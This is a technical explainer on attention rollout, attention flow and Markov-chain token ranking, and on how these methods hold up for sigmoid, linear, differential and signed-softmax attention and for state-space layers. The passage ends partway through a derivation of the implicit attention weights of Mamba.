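# Attention-flow analysis for attention that is signed or not normalised

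## What attention-flow methods compute, and what they assume

Attention-flow methods estimate how much each piece of a transformer's input contributes to what the model computes later. A transformer is the neural network behind most current language models and many image models. It splits its input into tokens, which may be fragments of words, patches of an image or columns of a table, and repeatedly mixes information between them. The mixing weights form matrices, which attention-flow methods combine by multiplying them, running a Markov chain on them, or treating the weights as pipe capacities and computing maximum flows. Researchers use the scores to study predictions, outline objects in images and decide which tokens a language model can drop from memory.

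Attention-flow methods were developed for softmax attention, whose weights are never negative and sum to one for each receiving token. Sigmoid attention, linear attention, differential attention and state-space layers can lack one or both of these properties. How much of each method's analysis still applies to these layers depends on where the method uses the two properties.

### Tokens, heads and the attention matrix

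A transformer represents each of its N tokens by a vector and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix X. Each layer adds its output to X instead of replacing it. This addition is the residual connection, and the running total that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors.

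Attention runs in several heads in parallel, each with its own learned query, key and value matrices. In the notation of *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, 2026), a head multiplies the vector of token i by these matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score for tokens i and j is the dot product of q_i and k_j divided by the square root of the key dimension. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights A_ij by taking the exponential of every score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials in that row. The head's output at token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j A_ij v_j.

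Each entry A_ij of the token-mixing matrix A is the weight of token j's value in the output at token i. In softmax attention, A is called the attention matrix and is row-stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and each row sums to one. Researchers say that token i "attends to" token j when A_ij is large.

A head also has a value map, the linear map that acts on a token's vector before and after the weighting. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, writes the attention block as a sum over heads. Each head h adds A_h X V_h O_h to the residual stream, where V_h is the head's value matrix and O_h is its output matrix. A_h mixes tokens, while V_h and O_h change each token's vector. Standard attention-flow methods keep A_h and discard V_h and O_h.

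### Attention rollout

An attention weight in the sixth layer of a model is hard to interpret on its own. If token 3 attends to token 5 there, it receives information from position 5 that has already been mixed over five layers and may have little to do with the fifth input token. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to trace such weights back to the input. Both first average the attention matrices of all heads in each layer.

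The first method is attention rollout. If we ignore the value map, a layer with a residual connection turns X into (I + A)X, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of I + A sums to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix and work with B = ½(I + A). The rollout over L layers is the product R = B_L ⋯ B_2 B_1. Its entry R_ij is the sum, over all paths from input token j to output token i, of the product of the weights along each path.

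Three tokens are enough to see this at work. Suppose the scores in the three rows are (ln 3, 0, 0), (ln 2, ln 2, 0) and (0, ln 3, 0). Softmax gives the matrix A below, and the last column shows the rollout of two layers that both have this matrix. (In a real model the layers differ.)

| Receiving token | Row of A | Row of B = ½(I + A) | Row of R = B·B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.67, 0.18, 0.15 |
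| 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.31, 0.54, 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |

The 0.20 at the lower left is the share of output token 3 that rollout traces to input token 1. It is the sum over three paths, which pass through token 1 (0.1 × 0.8), token 2 (0.3 × 0.2) and token 3 (0.6 × 0.1) in the middle. A product of row-stochastic matrices is row-stochastic, so every row of R again sums to one and an analyst can read its entries as shares.

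Abnar and Zuidema's own tests gave uneven support for rollout as a measure of importance. They first used a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced the input tokens one at a time with a placeholder and measured the change in the predicted probability. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout, but raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69. On a sentiment model, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead, no method got above 0.14.

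### Attention flow

The second method, attention flow, uses the same layered graph but treats each weight in B as a capacity, the most flow an edge can carry. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen output token, with the flow into each intermediate node equal to the flow out. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, and paths that share an edge must split its capacity.

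In the example, the flow between output token 3 and input token 1 is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, where each term is the smaller of the two capacities on a path. The scores for input tokens 2 and 3 are 0.7 and 0.8, whereas rollout gave 0.40 for both. The three flow scores sum to 1.9, so they are not shares of a total, and each comes from a separate optimisation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. On the verb task, flow did about as well as rollout in the last layer (0.70) and better in the third (0.70 against 0.51).

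One argument for attention flow came from game theory, where Shapley values divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players according to their average marginal contributions. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flows are Shapley values, at least within a layer, and that attention weights are not, outside degenerate cases. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) disputes this because a network can have several maximum flows that split the same total differently among the nodes. The flow through a given node is then not unique, whereas a Shapley value is. The objection is sound whenever the maximum flow is not unique, and it applies to softmax attention as much as to any other kind.

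### The attention matrix as a Markov chain

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) models one attention matrix at a time as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states are tokens, and A_ij is the probability of a step from token i to token j. A step from i to j means that i reads from j, so the walk moves in the opposite direction to the information. A token that the walk visits often is therefore one that other tokens read from heavily.

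If a row vector p holds the probability of being at each token, one step turns it into pA. If p puts all its probability on one token, the first step gives that token's row of A. If p is uniform, the first step gives the average of each column, a common measure of how much attention a token receives. Further steps account for indirect attention. A steady state is a probability vector v that a step leaves unchanged, so vA = v. Erel and colleagues call it TokenRank and use it to score each token's overall importance.

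In the example, the column averages of A are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so tokens 1 and 2 tie. The second step gives (0.44, 0.36, 0.20), the third gives (0.448, 0.352, 0.200), and the steady state is (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). The extra steps rank token 1 above token 2 because much of token 2's attention comes from token 3, which itself receives little.

Averaging A with the identity does not change the steady state, since vA = v implies v·½(I + A) = v. It only slows convergence to it. If the two-layer rollout above continued through twenty identical layers, all three rows would lie within 0.0001 of (0.45, 0.35, 0.20).

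Erel and colleagues use a technique from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to ensure that exactly one steady state exists. They replace A with αA + (1 − α)E, where every entry of E is 1/N. With probability α the walk follows the attention weights, and otherwise it jumps to a token chosen at random. In web ranking α is typically 0.85, according to *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025). That value moves the example's steady state to about (0.425, 0.355, 0.220), a little closer to uniform. Kim and Park use a personalised variant, in which jumps are more likely to land on recent tokens, to choose what a language model should keep in memory.

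Erel and colleagues tested TokenRank on image classifiers by masking the highest-ranked tokens first and recording how fast accuracy fell. They summarised each run by the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. TokenRank had the lowest area in all four model families, but its lead over column sums varied, from 0.26 against 0.27 in supervised vision transformers to 0.64 against 0.71 in DINOv2, a self-supervised image model. They masked tokens only in the first half of the layers and left the special summary tokens unmasked, because removing those made accuracy collapse immediately.

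### The theorem behind the steady state

The Perron–Frobenius theorem gives conditions for a steady state to exist and for it to be unique. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Oskar Perron proved in 1907 that a square matrix with only positive entries has a positive real eigenvalue r, called the Perron root, that is larger than the absolute value of every other eigenvalue. All eigenvectors for r are multiples of a single vector with positive entries, and no other eigenvalue has an eigenvector whose entries are all real and nonnegative. This holds for both row and column vectors.

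Georg Frobenius extended the result in 1912 to matrices that contain zeros. For any non-negative matrix, the largest eigenvalue in absolute value is still real and has a non-negative eigenvector, but there may be several such eigenvectors. Two further conditions restore the full theorem:

- Connectedness: a path of non-zero entries leads from every token to every other token (the technical word is "irreducible"). The eigenvector for r is then unique up to scale and positive throughout.
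- No cycles of fixed length: the lengths of the closed paths have no common divisor greater than one ("aperiodic"). Together with connectedness, this puts r strictly above all other eigenvalues in absolute value.

Each row of a row-stochastic matrix sums to one, so multiplying the matrix by a column of ones returns the column of ones, and r = 1. The matching row eigenvector, scaled to sum to one, is the steady state. It is unique because the graph is connected. Because the graph has no fixed cycles, repeated steps converge to the steady state from any starting point, at a speed that depends on the second-largest eigenvalue.

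Two tokens that attend only to each other show why the last condition matters. Their matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its unique steady state is (½, ½), but a walk that starts at token 1 alternates between the two tokens forever.

Softmax over finite scores makes every entry positive, so an unmasked attention matrix meets all of these conditions. In exact arithmetic, the disconnected or cyclic attention matrices that Erel and colleagues warn about can arise only where something sets entries to zero. The usual cause is the causal mask of text-generating models, which stops each token from attending to later ones. The first token can then attend only to itself, so every walk ends there and the steady state is (1, 0, …, 0) for any text. Random jumps give the other tokens non-zero scores but don't remove the bias towards the start.

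Products over layers have the same tendency. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that with a causal mask the context of each token converges exponentially towards the first token as depth grows. Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods only on a model without a mask, and they advised correcting for the number of tokens that each position can see. Concentration also occurs without a causal mask. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plots rollout for six language models, three of them without one, and finds it concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and almost the same from one sentence to the next.

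The methods lean on the assumptions in different ways:

| Method | Non-negative entries | Unit row sums | Connectedness | No fixed cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Needed to read entries as shares | Needed to read entries as shares, and the reason for the factor ½ | Not needed | Not needed |
| Attention flow | Needed for capacities | Not needed by the algorithm, but they set the scale of attention against the residual connection | Not needed | Not needed |
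| Steady state of A | Needed | Needed | Needed for unique, positive scores | Needed for repeated steps to converge |
| Steady state with random jumps | Needed | Needed | Supplied by the jumps | Supplied by the jumps |

### How rollout loses detail with depth

Rollout multiplies different matrices, so the eigenvalues of any single matrix do not determine how the product behaves. The usual tool for such products is the Dobrushin coefficient κ, which is half the largest L1 distance between any two rows of a matrix, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. For a row-stochastic matrix, κ ranges from 0, when all rows are the same, to 1, when two rows have no nonzero entries in the same column. In the example, rows 1 and 3 are the furthest apart, which gives κ(A) = 0.4.

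Two properties make the coefficient useful. First, if x holds one number per token, the gap between the largest and smallest entries of Ax is at most κ(A) times the same gap in x. Second, the coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients, even when the matrices differ.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, apply this theory to rollout. Let R be a rollout matrix for d tokens, let v be the average of its rows, and let Π be the matrix whose rows all equal v. Π has rank one and gives every output token the same mixture of inputs. They prove that the largest L1 distance between a row of R and v is at least κ(R) and at most 2(1 − 1/d)κ(R). The upper bound follows because a row's distance from the average row cannot exceed its average distance from all the rows. In the two-layer example, κ(R) is 0.47, the largest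 distance is 0.55, and the upper bound is 0.63.

A small coefficient therefore means that rollout barely distinguishes between output tokens, so one ranking of the inputs serves for all of them. That ranking need not be informative. Biccari and colleagues point out that the coefficient is zero both for a matrix of identical uniform rows and for a matrix that sends everything to one token.

They measured the coefficient in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers on data from 12,744 people, with three training runs at each depth. The models explained between 68 and 70 per cent of the variance at every depth, but the coefficient of the rollout, averaged over the test set, fell from about 0.17 at 3 layers to 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ at 11 and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ at 20.

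This decay is not mathematically guaranteed. For a single layer, κ(½(I + A)) is at most ½(1 + κ(A)), and multiplying these bounds across layers gives a bound for the whole rollout. But if κ(A) approaches one quickly enough with depth, that bound need not go to zero. Biccari and colleagues therefore treat the decay as an observation about their models.

If every layer gave all tokens the same row of attention weights, each factor ½(I + A) would exactly halve the difference between any two rows, and the coefficient after L layers would be 2^−L. That is 0.125 for 3 layers and about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ for 20, slightly below the measured values. Most of the measured decline is therefore what the fixed weight of one half would produce in any model whose attention rows are fairly similar. Biccari and colleagues report the coefficient only for trained models, so we can't tell from their results how much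 training contributed. They do compare the average row v in trained and untrained models. Its L1 distance from the uniform distribution was 0.018 before training and between 0.13 and 0.16 after.

They say explicitly that rollout scores are not causal effects and are not guaranteed to be faithful attributions of the predictions. They also compared rollout with a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values. On average, the two methods shared between 50 and 78 per cent of their top six variables, depending on depth, but the rank correlation across all 72 variables was close to zero.

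In Rola's results for the 24-layer DINOv2, the rollout averaged over 512 images has a coefficient of 0.0022. If rollout described the model accurately, every image patch would end up with almost the same representation. But the model's patch features support segmentation and depth estimation, which require patches to differ. Rola concludes that the parts of the network that rollout leaves out must keep the representations distinct.

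### What the methods leave out

Even for softmax attention, rollout, attention flow and the steady state describe only part of the computation, because their standard forms omit value maps, normalisation and feed-forward layers. Rollout and flow also give attention and the residual connection a fixed weight of one half each, whereas in a trained model the balance depends on the sizes of the vectors and, in DINOv2, on learned multipliers.

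Omitting the value maps has the largest effect on what the scores mean. If two heads had the same attention matrix and opposite value maps, their contributions would sum to zero, but the average of their attention matrices would still show strong mixing. Contributions can therefore cancel even in an ordinary softmax model, whose attention matrices have no negative entries. The scores also omit the size of the value vectors. The contribution of token j to token i has length A_ij times the length of token j's value vector after the output matrix, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector adds very little. Kim and Park correct for this by multiplying their PageRank scores by the length of each token's value vector, which accounts for the size of a contribution but not its direction.

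## Finding the token-mixing matrix and checking its signs and row sums

To apply these methods to a model without softmax attention, an analyst first has to recover the token-mixing matrix and check whether its entries are non-negative and whether each row sums to one. Much of this follows from the attention formula, but learned parameters, masks and later normalisation steps can change the answer for a particular model.

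### Recovering the matrix

Fast attention code rarely stores the token-mixing matrix. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) describes an implementation that works through the matrix in blocks and keeps only the queries, keys and values. A differential layer may never form its matrix. The code in *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), for example, runs ordinary attention twice and subtracts the outputs.

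An analyst can recompute the token-mixing matrix A from the queries and keys, using the model's own scaling, bias, position encoding and mask. Another way is to run the model's code with chosen values, since a head's output is linear in its values when the queries and keys are fixed. Feeding in the columns of an identity matrix as values returns the columns of A, and feeding in a single column of ones returns the row sums. Both results have to be read before any normalisation of the head's output.

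Multiplying the recovered matrix by the actual value vectors should reproduce the head's output up to rounding error. This test catches mistakes that row sums miss, such as pairing the wrong heads for subtraction, which Ye and colleagues warn against. That mistake produces a matrix that has exactly the expected row sums but isn't the one the model used.

State-space and delta-rule layers, which carry information forward in a running state, need further algebra before a matrix appears.

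### What each design allows

In the formulas below, s_ij is the score of tokens i and j, and N is again the number of tokens.

**Sigmoid attention** computes each weight from its own score: A_ij = 1/(1 + exp(−s_ij − b)), where b is a bias. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, but the weights aren't normalised across a row, so a row of N tokens can sum to anything between 0 and N. With no bias and all scores at zero, each weight is ½ and a row of 2,048 tokens sums to 1,024. Ramapuram and colleagues found that the large attention outputs this produces early in training were the main obstacle to making sigmoid attention work. They recommend b = −ln N, which turns the weight into exp(s_ij)/(exp(s_ij) + N). At zero scores the row then sums to N/(N + 1), just under one. For long inputs the sum approaches the average of exp(s_ij) over the row, so it no longer grows with length but can still differ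 from one. If every score were 1, for example, the sum would be about 2.7.

Actual models depart from this recipe. Most of the vision models that Ramapuram and colleagues trained had no bias, and one of their language-model experiments, with up to 4,096 tokens, used b = −10. When all scores are zero, that bias gives each visible token a weight of about 0.00005. Under a causal mask, token i attends to only i tokens, so in a 4,096-token sequence the first row would sum to about 0.00005 and the last to about 0.19. An analyst should read the bias from the model and plot row sums against position.

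**Softmax with an extra term in the denominator** keeps the weights positive, but each row sums to less than one. Ye and colleagues describe two versions. One adds 1 to the sum of exponentials, and the other, used in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, adds a learned amount for each head.

**Linear attention** replaces the exponential with a feature map φ, a function applied separately to queries and keys, so that a model can add up the keys once instead of comparing every pair of tokens. With the normalising denominator, A_ij = φ(q_i)·φ(k_j) / Σ_m φ(q_i)·φ(k_m), and every row sums to one by construction. If φ has only non-negative outputs, the matrix is row-stochastic and the softmax theory carries over. (If a query shares no active feature with any key, the denominator is zero, and code that adds a small constant to it returns a row of zeros.)

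Designers have mostly chosen non-negative feature maps. *cosFormer* (2022) reports better results with a map that sets negative features to zero than with two that keep them, and conjectures that negative similarities bring in irrelevant context. *ZeroS Linear Attention* (Lu, 2025) gives stability as the usual reason for the choice, and identifies a drawback, which is that a layer with positive weights can blend values but cannot subtract one from another.

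With a signed feature map, the denominator can come close to zero. Suppose a token has similarities of 3 and −2.9 to two others. Their sum is 0.1, so the weights are 30 and −29. If the second similarity moves to −3.1, the sum is −0.1 and the weights become −30 and 31. A small change in one key reverses both signs, although the row sum is one in both cases. Linear attention without the denominator avoids the division, but then neither the entries nor the row sums have a fixed scale.

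**Differential attention**, which *Differential Transformer* (2024) introduced, subtracts one softmax matrix from another: A = A₁ − λA₂. Each row of A₁ sums to one and each row of λA₂ sums to λ, so each row of A sums to exactly 1 − λ. For positive λ, every entry lies between −λ and 1. Take λ = 0.5 and two tokens:

| Receiving token | Row of A₁ | Row of A₂ | Row of A₁ − 0.5A₂ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
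| 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.7, −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.1, 0.6 | 0.5 |

In the original design, λ is a learned number shared by all heads in a layer. It starts at 0.2 in the first layer and closer to 0.8 in deeper ones, so the rows initially sum to 0.8 in the first layer and to little more than 0.2 in the deepest. Training then changes λ, sometimes by a large amount. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, found individual values of up to 2.15, and any λ above 1 makes the row sums negative.

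In the second version of the design, Ye and colleagues compute a separate λ for each token and head, using a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. Rows of the same matrix therefore have different sums.

**Signed softmax**, or Cog attention, comes from *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights* (2024). It applies softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restores their signs. The absolute weights in a row sum to one, which avoids a vanishing denominator, but the signed weights can sum to anything between −1 and 1. Scores of 2, 0.1 and −0.1 give weights of 0.77, 0.12 and −0.12. The last two tokens have almost the same score but opposite weights, because the formula jumps at zero. A long row of scores near zero can therefore hold a lot of negative weight even if no score is strongly negative. Recomputing this matrix can go wrong if the mask is applied first, because masks usually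 set scores to minus infinity, and taking absolute values would then give the masked tokens all the weight.

*Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) multiplies each softmax weight by its own score, so each weight takes the sign of its score and each row sums to the softmax-weighted average of its scores. Transformers still trained effectively with these weights. Another variant in the same paper rescales the multiplier to lie between 0 and 1, which makes every weight non-negative, so the signs can't always be determined from a design's name.

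| Design | Sign of entries | Row sum | Range of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Positive | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Softmax with extra term in denominator | Positive | Between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Sigmoid | Positive | Between 0 and N | 0 to 1 |
| Linear, with denominator, non-negative φ | Non-negative | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Linear, with denominator, signed φ | Either | 1 | Unbounded |
| Linear, no denominator, non-negative φ | Non-negative | Any non-negative number | 0 upwards |
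| Linear, no denominator, signed φ | Either | Any number | Unbounded |
| Differential, original | Either | 1 − λ, the same for a whole layer | −λ to 1 |
| Differential, second version | Either | 1 − λ, different for each token and head | −λ to 1, with λ below 1 |
| Signed softmax | Either | Between −1 and 1; absolute values sum to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Score times softmax | Either | Weighted average of the scores | Unbounded |

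### Three checks on a real model

Three numbers for each head, collected over a sample of inputs, show how far a model is from the softmax case:

- The smallest entry of A. A value below zero, beyond rounding error, rules out reading the matrix as probabilities or capacities.
- The spread of the row sums: at least the minimum, median and maximum, and preferably a plot by position.
- The negative share, which is the total size of the negative entries divided by the total size of all entries.

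In the two-token example the smallest entry is −0.2, both row sums are 0.5 and the negative share is 0.3/1.6, or 19 per cent.

Skianis and colleagues prove that the negative weights in a row of differential attention have a total magnitude of at most λ. If that total is n, the positive weights add up to 1 − λ + n, so the negative share is n/(1 − λ + 2n). For λ below 1, the share rises with n to a maximum of λ/(1 + λ) at n = λ, which is one third in the example. A row reaches this maximum only if A₁ and A₂ put their weight on entirely different tokens, so that the subtraction cancels nothing. At λ = 1 the share is always one half, and for larger λ it is more than half. A measured share outside these limits indicates an error in recovering the matrix.

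If a matrix has no negative entries but its rows don't sum to one, rescaling the rows can fix the sums, though that changes what the scores measure. Negative entries are harder to deal with.

### Normalisation after the head

A normalisation step between a head and its output matrix changes what the row sum means. The original differential design applies RMSNorm to each head's output, dividing the vector at each token by its root mean square (the square root of the mean of its squared entries). It then multiplies the result by 1 − λ_init, where λ_init is the fixed starting value of λ.

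Multiplying row i of A by 10 makes both the head's output at token i and its root mean square ten times larger, so dividing one by the other removes the change. A row of (0.7, −0.2) has the same effect as a row of (0.07, −0.02). In this design, the normalised output depends only on the proportions within the row and its overall sign, so the row sum of 1 − λ doesn't measure how strongly attention contributes relative to the residual connection.

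An analyst who needs the scale can include the normalisation in the matrix by dividing row i by the root mean square of the head's raw output at token i and multiplying by 1 − λ_init. Any learned scaling of individual channels belongs with the value map. The resulting matrix describes the computation exactly for that input, but the limits in the table no longer apply to its entries. Ye and colleagues calculate that if a head spread its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens with uncorrelated values, RMSNorm would magnify its output about 90 times.

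They blame this magnification for very large gradients and unstable training. The second version drops the step, so the row sums reach the output matrix unchanged. If a row sums to 0.05, the head's output for that token has been scaled down, and rescaling the row to sum to one would erase that information.

### How much attention is negative in trained models

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own 0.4-billion-parameter differential transformer on about 30 billion tokens of text because the original weights were not public. The model gave negative weights to a substantial fraction of context tokens, and these weights were generally larger in relative size in higher layers. Analysing only the lower layers would therefore understate the problem of negative weights.

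Except in the bottom layers, the same model was less sparse than a softmax transformer, with a smaller proportion of its weights close to zero. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a row spreads its weight, was higher when Kong and colleagues calculated it from absolute values rescaled to sum to one. Its absolute weights correlated more closely with a softmax model's weights than its signed weights did.

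Skianis and colleagues measured the negative share in small Backpack models, in which every word has a fixed set of vectors and each prediction is a weighted sum of them. The share was 45 per cent with differential weights and 39 per cent with signed softmax. Given the limit above, a share of 45 per cent over all entries requires an average λ of at least 0.82.

The trained model depended on these negative weights. Removing the inhibition from a finished differential Backpack raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 23.5 to 350, although a Backpack trained with softmax weights from the start was only about 1 point worse than the intact differential one. An analyst who sets negative weights to zero in a model that has learned to use them is therefore no longer describing that model.

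*Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) reports how often attention heads give a negative weight to the special token that marks the start of a text. In models with 125 million parameters, 50 per cent of signed-softmax heads and 41 per cent of differential heads did so, on average across layers. Softmax models tend to place much of their attention on this token, and it usually dominates the rollout, so a rollout that includes these signs will differ most from the usual one at that token.

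They also report higher entropy for both signed designs than for softmax, but their calculation would produce high values for almost any signed row. Entropy requires non-negative numbers, so they subtracted the smallest weight in a row from all the others and then rescaled. In a row of 100 tokens with weights of 0.9, −0.4 and 98 zeros, subtracting −0.4 gives every zero a weight of 0.4. The entropy is then 4.58, against a maximum of 4.61 for an even row. With absolute values it is 0.62. Kong and colleagues and Skianis and colleagues both used absolute values, so their results are better evidence that differential attention is more spread out.

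### Noise cancelling or negative relevance

*Differential Transformer* explains the subtraction by analogy with noise-cancelling headphones. Both softmax maps contain attention to irrelevant context, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share. In a retrieval test with the answer at the end of the context, the differential model put 0.40 of its normalised attention on the answer and 0.01 on the irrelevant text, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for a softmax transformer.

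Measurements by Kong and colleagues support half of this account. The two maps overlapped much more on unimportant tokens than on the 5 per cent with the highest scores, as cancellation requires. But cancellation should also leave many weights near zero, and Kong and colleagues found fewer of those. They argue instead that negative weights express negative relevance, meaning that the model marks a token as counting against something. In one example, the differential model must name the person who receives an object, and it gives a negative weight to the person who hands it over. In others, it gives negative weights to sarcastic phrases. These examples are hand-picked, so they do not show what most negative weights do.

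Skianis and colleagues reported a similar case, in which the weight of the "river" sense of *bank* fell from −0.10 to −0.50 in a financial sentence. They also ran a wider test by removing negative weights. This did slightly less damage after words with many meanings than after words with one meaning, and the most damage after tokens that are not words. The result suggests that ruling out wrong meanings is not the main use of negative weights, because removing them should then have done the most damage after words with many meanings.

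Kobyzev and colleagues object that negative weights may discard useful information, because earlier studies found that models need to attend to special tokens. Their design averages several sets of scores before a single softmax, so its matrix stays row-stochastic. At 1.2 billion parameters it averaged 48.9 per cent on eight benchmarks, against 47.6 for differential attention and 47.2 for softmax. This suggests that a model can get the benefit of differential attention without negative weights. It is weaker evidence that negative weights discard information, since a token with a weight of −0.4 changes the output more than one with a weight of 0.1.

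Another challenge comes from *NDT* (Ghoshal, Buckchash and colleagues, 2026), which adds the softmax maps with positive coefficients instead of subtracting them. Its best model classified 85.56 per cent of film reviews correctly, 1.36 points more than differential attention. A model with two maps and coefficients free to take either sign scored 85.19 per cent. With 25,000 test reviews, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the sign matters.

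Skianis and colleagues ran more direct controls. Differential weights lowered a Backpack's perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52. Adding the two maps instead of subtracting them achieved 28 per cent of that reduction, and signed softmax achieved none. In an ordinary transformer of the same size, however, differential attention hardly changed perplexity (21.00 against 21.09). They say this is because an ordinary transformer can already subtract using its value and output matrices, whereas a Backpack's word vectors are the same in every context.

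### Why a sign means nothing without the value map

Take the output of head h, A_h X V_h O_h, and reverse the sign of every entry in A_h and in V_h:

(−A_h) X (−V_h) O_h = A_h X V_h O_h.

The two minus signs cancel, so the head's output, and everything the model computes from it, stays the same. Every weight that was negative is now positive. (If several heads share their values, reversing O_h instead of V_h works equally well.)

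In signed softmax, both versions exist as ordinary models. Negating the query matrix negates every score, which flips every sign in A and leaves the absolute weights unchanged. Negating the value matrix as well restores the original output. Two training runs could therefore produce models that make identical predictions on every text but have opposite signs on every attention weight.

Softmax attention avoids this problem only because its formula fixes the scale and sign of A_h. Dividing A_h by any non-zero number and multiplying V_h by the same number would leave the output unchanged, but only one choice gives a non-negative matrix whose rows sum to 1. The convention is weaker for differential attention, whose rows have positive sums as long as λ is below 1. This fixes the matrix's overall sign, but not whether a positive weight supports or opposes a given prediction.

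Rollout doesn't respect the equivalence, because it adds the identity to A and ignores the value map. Suppose two layers both have the differential matrix from the earlier example. Rollout multiplies ½(I + A) by itself. After the flip it multiplies ½(I − A) by itself:

| Score for output token 1 | From input token 1 | From input token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original signs | 0.73 | −0.17 |
| Signs flipped in A and in the value map | 0.03 | 0.04 |

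The model is the same in both rows, but input token 2 goes from a negative score to the higher of two positive ones.

The flip does not change the absolute size of each weight or whether two weights within a head have the same sign. If A_ij and A_ik have opposite signs, the head adds one value vector and subtracts the other. The tokens do not necessarily have opposing effects, though, since their value vectors may also point in opposite directions. The full contribution of token j to token i, which is A_ij times token j's value vector after the output matrix, is also unaffected by the flip and has a definite direction. Skianis and colleagues rely on this when they interpret the negative weight on the river sense of *bank*. They know what subtracting that vector does because they know which words it makes more likely.

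A model can subtract even if its token-mixing matrix has no negative entries. Kong and colleagues also built a method that leaves the softmax weights unchanged and subtracts a learned transformation from the head's output. In a comparison of small models, it scored 42.8 on average, close to differential attention (42.9) and above softmax (42.4). The three checks don't detect this subtraction because it takes place entirely in the value map.

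To see its effect on attention, they looked for a matrix that turns the original values into the modified output. When there are more tokens than value dimensions, many matrices do this equally well. Their main method, the pseudoinverse, gives the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't measure what the model did.

### Averaging over heads

Averaging the heads of a layer is a rough approximation even for softmax attention, because it ignores the differences between their value maps. For signed attention, the average also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign for each head. If two heads have the same matrix A, their average is A. Negating one head's matrix and its value map leaves the model unchanged but makes the average zero. A layer with 16 heads has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sign assignments.

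Ye and colleagues illustrate the same point with a pair of softmax heads. If two heads share their values and have exactly opposite output matrices, O and −O, together they compute (A₁ − A₂)XVO, which is differential attention with λ = 1. An analyst who treats them as two softmax heads would average their attention to ½(A₁ + A₂), while one who treats them as a single differential head would use A₁ − A₂. Ye and colleagues doubt that training often produces exactly opposite matrices, but approximately opposite ones would be enough to make the average misleading.

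Averaging absolute values removes the dependence on the flip, but it also treats heads that cancel each other as if they reinforced each other. In the differential model of Kong and colleagues, it would also bring the matrix closer to a softmax model's, hiding the feature under study.

A safer method combines contributions before reducing them to numbers. For each pair of tokens, it multiplies A_ij in each head by token j's value vector and that head's output matrix, adds the resulting vectors over all heads, and takes the length of the sum. Flips leave this length unchanged, and heads that cancel each other add nothing to it. The calculation must use the normalised matrix wherever a normalisation step follows the head. The length is never negative, so it can serve as a weight or a capacity, but it doesn't show whether token j pushed token i's representation towards or away from a particular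 prediction.

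## Token-mixing matrices in state-space, delta-rule and hybrid models

State-space and delta-rule layers mix tokens without comparing every pair. They process a sequence in order, and at each token they update a fixed-size block of numbers called the state. Earlier tokens affect the output only through this state. *TokenGate* (2026), which presents a method for dropping unimportant tokens from a language model's input, therefore describes the recurrent layers of one such model as having no attention weights. The model's code does not compute any, but the state is a weighted sum of earlier inputs, and expanding the update rule token by token gives the weights.

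### Unrolling Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did this for Mamba, a widely used state-space layer. Mamba handles each channel, meaning each coordinate of the tokens' vectors, separately. For one channel, let x_t be the input at token t, y_t the output and h_t the state, a list of n numbers. The layer computes

h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t and y_t = C_t h_t.

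Ā_t is a diagonal matrix of decay factors between 0 and 1 (the bar distinguishes it from the token-mixing matrix A). The column B_t writes the input into the state and the row C_t reads it out. Starting from an empty state, the second output is

y_2 = C_2 Ā_2 B_1 x_1 + C_2 B_2 x_2.

Continuing in this way gives the weight of token j at any later token i:

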